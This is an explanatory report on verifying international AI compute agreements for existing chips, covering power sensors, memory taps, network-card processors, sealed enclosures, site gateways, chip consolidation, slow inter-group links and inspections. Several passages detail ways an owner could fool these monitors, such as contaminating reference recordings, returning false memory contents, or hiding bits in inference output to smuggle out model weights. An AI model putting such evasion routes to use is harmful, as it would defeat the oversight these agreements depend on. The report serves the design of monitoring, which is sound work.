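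For an agreement between rivals, the worst obstacle may be that one side refuses the update altogether. Beijing was already questioning Nvidia about back doors when the location feature was still optional. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington may demand monitoring of exported chips throughout their working lives. A government with such worries is unlikely to order its companies to install American firmware, especially firmware that stops working without a license. Nvidia also has little commercial leverage, since in August 2026 it put its revenue from Chinese data centers at close to zero. American officials would be just as unwilling to run code signed by Huawei.

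The parties could avoid foreign code if each chipmaker wrote and signed firmware for its own chips, following a shared, published specification. Huawei would write the reply function for its Ascend chips, Nvidia would write the one for its GPUs, and both sides would operate landmarks. Each verifier would have to trust that the rival's chipmaker had not given some chips a second identity or kept a few off the list. Inspectors could test this by picking chips at random and comparing their signed replies with the physical hardware, so they would still need access to the buildings. This approach would leave out smuggled Nvidia chips in China, because no company there could sign new firmware for them and their holders would have to admit to having them.

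## Attaching new hardware to old chips

Rival states have good reason to refuse each other's firmware, and many older chips have no signing key. A retrofit avoids both problems because the evidence comes from a separate device that both sides can design, take apart and check. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits could be especially useful in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips.

A device beside a chip can only report what reaches it. An owner could feed it false readings, send forbidden work through another connection, or move the chip to a different machine. A good device therefore has to collect useful data and be hard to separate from the chip.

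### Measuring a chip's power supply

The simplest retrofit is a sensor on the cable that powers the accelerator. Training a model and running a finished one to answer requests (inference) produce different patterns of current in the cable, which the sensor can measure. The sensor fits any make of chip and requires the owner's permission to install, but no help from the chipmaker. It can't identify which model is running.

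Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The method has four steps:

1. The verifier records the current while the owner runs only declared work.
2. A statistical model learns from these recordings how the declared work normally looks.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold above which a five-second stretch counts as unusual.
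4. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold.

The verifier needs no examples of cheating to set up the monitor. In the test, the model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference. On the final test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, usually within about three seconds.

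The reference recordings are the weak point because the owner controls the chip while the verifier makes them. When Kimpson mixed 18 stretches of training into the 340 that set the threshold, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely and raised no alarm. It still reacted to ordinary training, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the fault. A verifier would have to supervise the recordings and then run its own disguised training to test the monitor.

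The test also used only one GPU running a small model, which is far from the conditions in a data center. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors could only follow up patterns that appeared on many chips at once. The probe also missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the server. Kimpson assumed that the owner couldn't touch the probe.

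Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognize training from labeled examples. According to Kimpson, one by Gargiulo and Kulp was 97 percent accurate on model families it had not been trained on. But when Kimpson tried their two published versions on the H200 recordings, one missed a disguised training run and the other labeled every honest stretch of prompt reading as training. Recording the declared work on the owner's machine seems better for a treaty, provided the verifier can control the recording.

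Baker and colleagues propose using power sensors for a broader check called compute accounting. The sensors establish how many hours the chips were busy, and the verifier works out how much of that time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the owner declares a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilization was 30 percent, the declared run would have taken 69 million chip-hours, or 96 percent of the total. At 40 percent utilization, it would have taken only 52 million, leaving 20 million unaccounted for, which is equivalent to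 about 28,000 chips running for the whole 30 days.

Even if the sensors were perfectly accurate in both cases, the verifier would not know whether a very large hidden job existed. It could narrow the range by rerunning part of the declared work on similar chips. In related work, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the limit on hidden computation tightens sharply once a verifier can do this.

### Reading memory through a spare slot

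An accelerator keeps the model and its intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read this memory over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest plugging a guarantee processor into an unused slot. The trays in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have eight slots for storage drives, and some of them may be free.

Memory contents are much stronger evidence than power readings. The device could save a fingerprint of the memory at random moments during a training run. The owner would later give the verifier the full memory contents that match two of these fingerprints, along with the code and data that lead from one to the other. The verifier would rerun that stretch of training and compare the results.

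To protect the owner's secrets, the rerun would take place on what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, and the owner would control what information leaves the cluster.

This design depends on the chipmaker more than a power sensor does. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory. An owner of Hopper GPUs might therefore have to choose between using that mode to give a verifier attestation reports and letting an outside device read the memory. On Ascend chips, the design would work only if Huawei also let outside devices read the memory.

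The slot device is also fairly easy to deceive. Its requests reach the GPU through other parts of the server, which the owner controls. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled owner might return false memory contents.

Baker and colleagues describe a test that could help, in which the verifier sends a chip enough random data to fill most of its memory and then asks for it back. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which takes a second or two to transfer over PCIe. If the same data comes back promptly, the chip had little room for anything else. The test proves only what was in memory at that moment, though, and the owner could still move the GPU to another server afterward.

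### Replacing the management controller

Most servers contain a small computer, the baseboard management controller, that monitors temperature and power and lets operators manage the machine remotely. In some newer servers it sits on a plug-in module that follows an open standard, so a technician can replace the module without changing the main circuit board. Petrie and Aarne note that the module in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks is slightly smaller than the standard specifies but has the same electrical connections.

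A guarantee processor on this module would have the board's power readings and could perhaps read the accelerators' memory over PCIe. Installing it would require cooperation from the server maker and the owner. The chips' speed depends much less on this controller than on the network card, so adding the processor here would probably disturb normal work less than adding it to the network card.

But the data that accelerators exchange doesn't pass through the controller, which makes it easier for an owner to supply false readings. Many older servers also have the controller built into the main board, so they can't take a new module. The controller is probably most useful as a second record. If it reports that a server was idle while a separate power meter shows a heavy load, an inspector has a reason to visit.

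### Replacing the network card

During a large training run, GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, but data for other servers goes through network cards. Large training clusters commonly have one card for each GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. The newest cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and owners can install cards from different makers. Amazon, for example, puts its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

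During training, network cards carry model weights, training data and gradients (the corrections that chips share as a model learns). Inference needs far less traffic if each server answers requests by itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for recording a data center's traffic, assumes that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second and that each token takes about 200 bytes to send, including its packaging. Eight GPUs would then send about 3.2 megabytes per second. A single modern card can carry 100 gigabytes per second, about 30,000 times as much.

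Volume alone can therefore expose a crude lie, such as declaring inference while using most of the cards' capacity. To catch a careful one, the verifier has to match the traffic to the declared work. Petrie and Aarne's design would do it roughly like this:

1. Before the job starts, the owner declares which cards will exchange data.
2. The guarantee processor on each card creates an encryption key and shares it only with the cards on that list. Other machines can't read the traffic.
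3. As the job runs, the owner's software reports every operation, including the block of memory it used, the calculation and where the result went. Together these reports form a compute graph, a map of the whole job.
4. The processor picks operations at random, repeats part of each calculation and compares the answer with the reported result. For data from another server, it checks that the sending card vouched for the same data.
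5. The processor applies the agreement's rules to the compute graph and signs a certificate if the job complies. The verifier receives the certificate but not the model.

The processor can be much slower than the accelerator because it repeats only a sample of its operations. If an owner falsified 1 percent of the operations, 500 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 1 percent of the time. Petrie and Aarne would like a processor with about 1/192 the speed of a Blackwell GPU. To reduce the risk that one manufacturer has planted a back door, they suggest using three processors from different makers and acting on the majority's answer.

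The same cards could enforce a cap on training computation by counting operations. Suppose server A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to server B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two servers performed only 3,000. So each card sends a list with a separate count for every server that contributed. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million sources would be about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

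An owner could try to avoid the cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones and passing the half-trained model from one to the next as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would allow such data only after an auditor approved it or several months had passed. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten rounds and about 30 months.

The hardest part is showing that the recorded traffic came from the declared job and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, and Petrie and Aarne think their method of checking the compute graph needs significant research. The verifier can't keep all the data for later study, because at 100 gigabytes per second a one-terabyte drive fills in 10 seconds. The cards would have to save random samples or fingerprints instead.

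Traffic between GPUs in the same server never reaches the network card, but this gap hardly matters for a cap on very large training runs. Eight H100s running at a third of their peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²² operations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time would take almost 5,000 such servers, which would have to exchange results through their cards.

The gap matters much more if the agreement also forbids running certain models. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters, and sending out the model's answers takes very little network traffic. The gap is also wider in rack-scale systems. The 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's newer racks have about as much computing power as 180 H100s, so they could perform almost 5 × 10²³ operations in 90 days without using a network card. The card could collect more information by reading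 the GPUs' memory, but the owner could falsify those readings, just as they could with a device in a spare slot.

An owner can also get around the card by adding a second one that nobody has checked, or by moving the GPUs to a server with an ordinary card. The design therefore works only if the hardware is sealed in some way. It also needs help from the companies that run data centers. Petrie and Aarne expect that the largest could replace their network equipment and software, but at considerable cost.

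Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder measure that avoids most of the analysis. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have only a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry text but not the gradients of a large training run. They think this would probably need only minor modifications to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, although the verifier would need physical access. The measure suits old chips because many of them will be doing inference anyway. An owner who later wanted to use them in a permitted large training run would have to ask for the limit to be removed.

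### Sealing the server

A secure enclosure keeps the chip and the device that monitors it together. It collects no evidence about the computation itself, but it can show that nobody has opened the server, unplugged the guarantee processor or added a cable. Petrie and Aarne describe three levels of protection:

- A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals and locks like those that protect nuclear material. Spies reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but breaking thousands of them in one data center without leaving a trace would be much harder.
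- A more secure casing has a fine wire mesh in its walls. The device derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so a hole in the wall destroys the key and the device can no longer sign reports.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerator permanently when its sensors detect a breach. Engineers could add charged capacitors to an existing board to destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when the power is off.

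If inspectors visit regularly, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough to verify past work. An enclosure that destroys the chips when it detects tampering is useful if the agreement must also stop a party from breaking the seals and using the chips freely after it withdraws. Many governments would hesitate to install one, since a false alarm would destroy expensive hardware.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break even the best current enclosures, though nobody knows how much it would cost per device. That cost matters because a cheater would have to open thousands of servers to get a useful cluster. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such protection. IBM and Private Machines sell these products for security processors, which are much smaller than servers.

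AI chips are harder to seal because they give off so much heat. A Blackwell B200 can use 1,200 watts, so eight can produce nearly 10 kilowatts of heat and 72 can produce about 86 kilowatts. An air-cooled server needs openings for airflow, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks use liquid cooling. The hoses could pass through the enclosure wall, or the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat out through an exchanger at the wall.

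Repairs are the other difficulty. At the GPU failure rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, an eight-GPU server would have a failure every 13 or 14 months, and a 72-GPU rack would have one every six or seven weeks. Fixing any failure that needs more than a restart requires breaking the seal and applying a new one under supervision.

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators so that the system can tolerate some failures. This would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where one failed chip disrupts the grid of connections around it.

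Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, since they don't have to fit around each type of accelerator. In the extreme case, the enclosure is the whole data center. But with a larger enclosure, one successful break-in exposes more chips, and more repairs take place inside the sealed area.

### Recording traffic at the edge of a site

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed leaves the servers alone and records everything that enters or leaves the building. They intend it as a retrofit for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more. It would work in five steps:

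1. Every data cable between the accelerators and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where an owner could hide a message. It uses random numbers that both sides generate together, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. A processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes.
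4. The owner stores the full contents.
5. The verifier later picks hashes at random. For each one, the owner must produce the matching contents and show, in a secure facility, that the declared work generated them.

If the owner misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters send part of the light in the optical fibers to each party, so both can check what the gateway did, and the owner can confirm that only hashes went out.

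The gateway doesn't prevent forbidden work inside the building, but it makes it hard to get the results out unnoticed. The biggest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Inference is slightly random, so an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a check. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

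Cankaya and colleagues would reduce the leak by making inference exactly repeatable, which some companies can already do under fixed conditions. Their scheme also assumes that data could not leave any other way, so someone would have to guard against radio signals and people carrying drives out.

A gateway of this kind could be ready sooner than a new network card for every server, because nobody has to open the servers. It would protect an agreement less well if the danger is what a party does with a model inside its own facilities, such as using it for weapons research.

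### Chips of any make

Baker and colleagues argue that separate devices are the best way to adapt existing hardware for verification. A chip that both runs the AI work and verifies it has to balance speed against security, whereas a sensor or network tap can have a simple, open design that rival states develop together. Each side could scan the devices, tear down a random sample, watch their manufacture and keep them off the internet.

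A tap on the network between servers can use fairly open standards, and it works for an A100 without attestation, an Ascend chip that an American verifier distrusts, or a TPU that never leaves Google's buildings. Taps on the faster connections, which link accelerators to each other and to their memory, are not realistic for old chips. They would need redesigned hardware, because NVLink is Nvidia's own technology and accelerators come packaged with their memory.

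Interpreting the readings still requires knowledge of each type of chip. A power signature from an H200 is little help in interpreting one from an Ascend 910B, so the verifier would need recordings from every chip model. It could buy some of the rival's chips and test them, but those might contain hidden functions that distort the results. Simulating the chips in software would avoid that risk, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes around 10,000 times as much computation.

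Baker and colleagues list the research that a verifier would need first. Someone has to design the taps and sensors or find suitable existing ones, work out how to match traffic to code, and predict how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use. The verifier also needs tamper-proof server enclosures, trusted clusters, and ways to recognize fabricated training records. Even then, Baker and colleagues expect the devices to leave a sizable margin of error, which makes them better suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share of computing power can do less harm.

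### What existed by late 2026

The published evidence comes from small experiments and designs. A prototype guarantee processor that measures power in fine detail existed by the time of Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report. In 2026, the company Amodo Design was hosting GPUs with current sensors attached for security research, including the one Kimpson used. Cankaya and colleagues also point to TamperSec, a project working on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators.

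Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packets at that speed, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

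Funding has been modest. ARIA, a British government agency that finances high-risk research, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's series, and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, supported Kimpson. Petrie and Aarne estimate that full development would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, most of it for the guarantee processor and the compute graph. Even $100 million would be less than 0.1 percent of Nvidia's estimated revenue from the H100 and H200.

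In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of a guarantee processor would take under two years, so a well-funded team that started then might have finished by now. Petrie and Aarne estimated one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure, and two to four years to deploy the whole system if it proves easy to integrate. If it doesn't, deployment would have to wait for chipmakers to build it in. Their 2027 goal for deployment at scale now looks out of reach. On their two-to-four-year estimate, a serious effort that began in January 2027 would finish between early 2029 and early 2031.

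If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, the chips in use at the end of 2026 would supply about 16 percent of it by the end of 2028 and 3 percent by the end of 2030. Retrofits would still be worth having, because most of the chips that need them will be ones that companies buy in 2027 and 2028 without verification features. Server makers could prepare for retrofits cheaply by including a free slot, a replaceable network card and room for an enclosure in the servers they sell now.

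### Fitting 2.5 million servers

If the world has 20 million accelerators, all in servers of eight, it has 2.5 million servers. A crew that fits a device to each of 10 servers a day, 250 days a year, would finish 2,500 servers a year. Equipping every server within a year would take 1,000 crews.

The number of crews depends mostly on which device they install. Each row below uses 20 million chips and 250 working days. The pace of work, the four servers per rack and the 1,000 sites are illustrative assumptions.

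| Device | Number of places to visit | Assumed pace of one crew | Crews needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sensors or a new card in each server | 2.5 million servers | 10 a day | 1,000 |
| Sealed enclosure around each server | 2.5 million servers | 2 a day | 5,000 |
| Power meter on each rack of four servers | 625,000 racks | 20 a day | 125 |
| Gateway at the edge of each site | 1,000 sites | 1 a week | 20 |

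Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off between effort and accuracy. They think that keeping errors small may require a device for every chip, but that one per rack would be enough if the parties can accept larger errors.

A crew would probably need two technicians, plus one observer from each side, so 1,000 crews would mean 4,000 people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $600 million a year. Governments could afford that, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't train that many people. Manufacturing may be a tighter limit. If every GPU needs its own network card, manufacturers would have to produce 20 million of them, using a design that both sides have checked. For comparison, analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

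Installing the devices would go fastest at the seven largest owners, because much of their capacity is in very large buildings where a crew could work for months without traveling. Small cloud companies would take longer, and chips that their owners hide would get no devices.

### Downtime, warranties and cost

If installation takes each server out of service for four hours, the world loses less than 0.05 percent of a year's computing time. But servers work in step during a large training run, so taking them out one at a time would repeatedly interrupt the job. Upgrading the whole cluster between runs would be easier. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers, and 90 crews could finish it in two weeks if each crew upgraded 10 servers a day. At an accounting cost of $5,000 per GPU per year, leaving the whole cluster idle for those two weeks would cost the owner about $19 million.

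Rack-scale systems would take longer to retrofit. A crew may have to disconnect cooling lines to reach some parts, and one mistake could put 72 GPUs out of service. But the 72 GPUs share one frame, so a single enclosure could cover all of them.

Warranties could cause more disputes than the installation itself. A server maker could refuse to repair a machine after outsiders have opened it and added hardware, especially if that hardware carries the cluster's traffic or affects cooling. An agreement would have to require makers to keep honoring their warranties, or make the verifier pay for damage. This is less of a problem for the oldest chips, because many of their warranties will have expired.

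Nobody has published a price for a finished device. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would tolerate an increase in total cost of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with strong support from the top. The chips in an eight-GPU H100 server cost about $200,000 new, so 5 percent of that would be $10,000. Spending that much on each of 2.5 million servers would cost $25 billion, compared with roughly $340 billion to replace their 20 million H100s with newer chips of the same total capacity.

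After four years, the same eight GPUs might sell for $48,000, so a $10,000 device would cost about 21 percent of their value. An owner would have good reason to scrap the server instead, and the parties might find it cheaper to buy the oldest chips and destroy them than to fit them with an elaborate device.

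## Moving old chips into monitored sites or switching them off

Fitting old servers with verification devices may cost too much to be worthwhile, and devices for newer servers are probably years away. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor the building. If they know which rack holds a chip, can confirm that nobody has moved it, and control the cables that leave the room, they don't need data from the chip. Consolidating old chips into a few declared sites would make this practical.

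Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. But Koopmanschap and Barten list consolidation, or moving chips into fewer data centers, under only one of the eight proposals they compared. This is a slight undercount, because Scher and Thiergart's report is another of the eight, and they suggest it too.

### The 2025 draft agreement

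Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out consolidation terms as a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The researchers concede that the political will for this doesn't exist today. The consolidation terms could also serve a less strict agreement:

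- Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored site.
- Parties have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and move them. The list gives each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and internal links, and parties must update it at least every 90 days.
- Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and an international technical body, acting as the verifier, must approve the move.
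- Parties must keep the number of sites small enough to monitor. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an international airport.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner may keep fewer chips than this outside monitored sites, but may not split up a larger cluster to get under the limit.

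The limit also applies to memory, which matters for older chips. An 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of its speed. Seventeen of them would count as a covered cluster, although together they are only as fast as five or six H100s.

Scher and colleagues also give a staged timetable that starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
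|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | None |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need for a prohibited run. But the timetable doesn't match the 120-day rule, because it allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. The day 1 deadline is feasible only if governments have located the largest sites, trained inspectors and prepared the security equipment before the agreement takes effect.

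### Moving, counting and watching the chips

Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with monitoring added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move. For those in between, the decision would depend on whether the building can be made secure. A move would work roughly like this:

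1. The owner declares the chips and gives notice of the move.
2. The verifier approves the destination and the route.
3. Inspectors compare the serial numbers with the declaration, seal the crates and record who takes custody at each handover.
4. At the new site, they check the seals and count the chips again before technicians install them.
5. Cameras and inspectors watch the racks, and guards search whatever leaves the site.
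6. The verifier takes a chip off the site's list only when it has confirmed the chip's destruction or its arrival at another declared site.

The draft requires notice and approval and lets inspectors observe transfers, but it does not specify the methods of transport. Seals are a natural choice because nuclear inspectors already rely on them. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in place.

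Monitoring a site's exits also has precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 INF Treaty to give up most of their intermediate-range missiles. For up to 13 years, inspectors could monitor former missile factories, weigh vehicles as they left and, in some cases, x-ray them. A GPU is much smaller than a missile, so guards at a data center would have to search vans and bags as well as trucks.

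The number of inspectors needed depends on the number of sites. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock requires about five people. If two rival states each kept one inspector on duty at each of 1,000 sites, they would need about 10,000 people in total. At $150,000 per person per year, that would cost about $1.5 billion a year. The United States has only two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear plants, but rival governments don't operate those plants.

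Failed chips will take up much of the inspectors' time. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 30 GPU failures a day, though many would be temporary. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the verifier certifies that it has been destroyed, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and take them away.

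An owner could also put dead boards with valid serial numbers in the racks and move the working chips elsewhere. Inspectors who only counted labels would miss this. To detect it, they could pick servers at random and have them complete a known calculation within a time that only working chips could meet.

### Permitted work

Under the draft, owners could keep running existing AI models and non-AI software on consolidated chips. They could also do training runs below 10²² operations without approval. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the owner would have to show the verifier the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices out of the building. The verifier could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

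Most of the chips would probably serve existing models, since that is their most valuable permitted use. The verifier therefore has to distinguish serving a model from training one. Attached power sensors might help, and the verifier can also arrange the cables so that the chips serve models well but train them badly.

### Slow links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose allowing fast links within each group of 128 chips but only very slow links outside it. This limit depends on how large models are trained. Developers usually give each group a full copy of the model and its own share of the text, so the groups must exchange gradients after every training step to keep the copies identical, but serving a model doesn't require this exchange.

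Scher and Thiergart calculated how slow the outside links should be using Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained with 128 H100s sharing each copy:

1. Each parameter has a gradient that takes up two bytes, so one exchange carries about 810 gigabytes.
2. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so a group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
3. When the model reads text, 16 chips process about 5,000 tokens per second, so 128 chips would process 40,000.
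4. It takes 17 bits to identify a token, so 40,000 tokens per second need only 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much capacity on the outside links as serving does. The serving figure is rough because it assumes 128 chips work eight times as fast as 16.

A cheater would use methods that need less communication. In published experiments, groups of chips trained separately for 100 steps or more between exchanges with little loss of quality, though the models had at most about a billion parameters. In another experiment, researchers compressed the gradients by a factor of 117 while adapting an existing model. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater could combine the two savings and reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second.

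One proposal is to limit traffic to 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction. That is enough for text, but exchanging compressed gradients would take about 18 hours instead of 10 minutes, making training about 100 times slower. This slowdown may not last, because another 100-fold reduction in the traffic that training needs would bring it almost within the limit.

Splitting the model across groups, with each group handling some of its layers, would not help the cheater much. Each group would have to send the next a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the proposed limit would hold such a training run to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

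At 1 megabit per second, loading the model would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange gradients then, but about 28,000 training steps would pass between exchanges, far more than the 500 tested in the experiments. Cameras and inspectors would confirm the position of the switch. Each group might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training.

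The limit on links has some gaps:

- Images and video take up much more data than text. Some groups might have to handle only text, while others work under closer supervision.
- A developer can use one model to generate training data for another. Generating text looks the same as serving, so slow links wouldn't stop that part of the work.
- A group of 128 H100s is powerful on its own. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months without any outside link.

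Slow links therefore better suit an agreement that caps training at, say, 10²⁶ operations, which a single group would need 25 years to perform. Enforcing the 2025 draft would require smaller groups or additional checks. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the equipment would take less than two years to develop, and that unplugging cables would work until then.

### Checks by people and repeated workloads

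Scher and Thiergart propose also giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the owner runs an approved job. The inspectors would record the chips' power use and traffic, and the verifier could later compare the chips' behavior with the recordings without seeing the code again. This addresses the main weakness of Kimpson's power monitor, because an inspector who reads the code can confirm that a recording contains only the declared work. The owner can use harmless text for the recording so that inspectors don't see sensitive data.

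These inspectors would still learn valuable software secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live at the site for a time, with limits on contact with their home country. If AI development is moving fast, what they know could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

The verifier can also repeat a sample of the declared work. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips divides its records into one-hour pieces for each group of 128 chips, which makes about 560,000 pieces a month. If 1 percent of the pieces were falsified, a random sample of 300 would expose this about 95 percent of the time, as in the census. A separate group of 128 chips of the same type could repeat those 300 pieces in less than two weeks.

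As with the gateway at the edge of a site, the owner has to hand over fingerprints of the results before the verifier chooses which pieces to repeat. Otherwise, the owner could do the declared work for only those pieces. For chips that serve customers, the records also contain the customers' questions, so the repeats would have to run on a trusted cluster like the one Baker and colleagues propose.

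Such a cluster may take years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might need a new building in a neutral country, and they worry that any company in the chip supply chain could have built in a weakness.

Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on staff could be ready soonest, because whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. A large data center employs technicians, guards and engineers, and any of them might notice chips leaving at night or work that doesn't match the declaration. But Baker and colleagues think it's unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government could also assign the secret work to a few people it trusts.

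### Agreements that existing hardware can verify

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that states could verify some AI agreements with hardware that already exists. They rated examples from five families of agreements:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
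|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

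The agreements that states could verify today don't depend on knowing what a chip computes. For example, states that jointly fund an AI center can see from the inside how it spends the money. The risk of misuse limits these agreements politically, because a state that shares chips or knowledge must be willing to accept that risk.

Rules about computation in data centers matter most for legacy chips, but they cannot be verified today. One way to verify them would require special hardware in data centers and a shared data center that both sides have checked. Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of intense work could make this possible.

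They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

These assumptions explain much of the apparent disagreement with Scher and colleagues, who believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect now. Scher's group accepts foreign inspectors inside data centers and would switch off any chips the inspectors can't verify. Harack and colleagues look for methods that let sensitive work continue in secret. Which assessment a government chooses depends mostly on how much intrusion and lost computing it will accept.

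### Switching chips off

Under the 2025 draft, if the verifier can't get enough assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors or approved devices then check continuously that the chips stay off.

It is much easier to show that a chip is off than to show what it is computing. A technician can disconnect the power cables, an inspector can seal the connection, and a camera can watch the seal. Every chip stops working without electricity, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the chip is designed. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. Consolidating chips makes a shutdown simpler, because the operator can cut the power to the whole site from one point.

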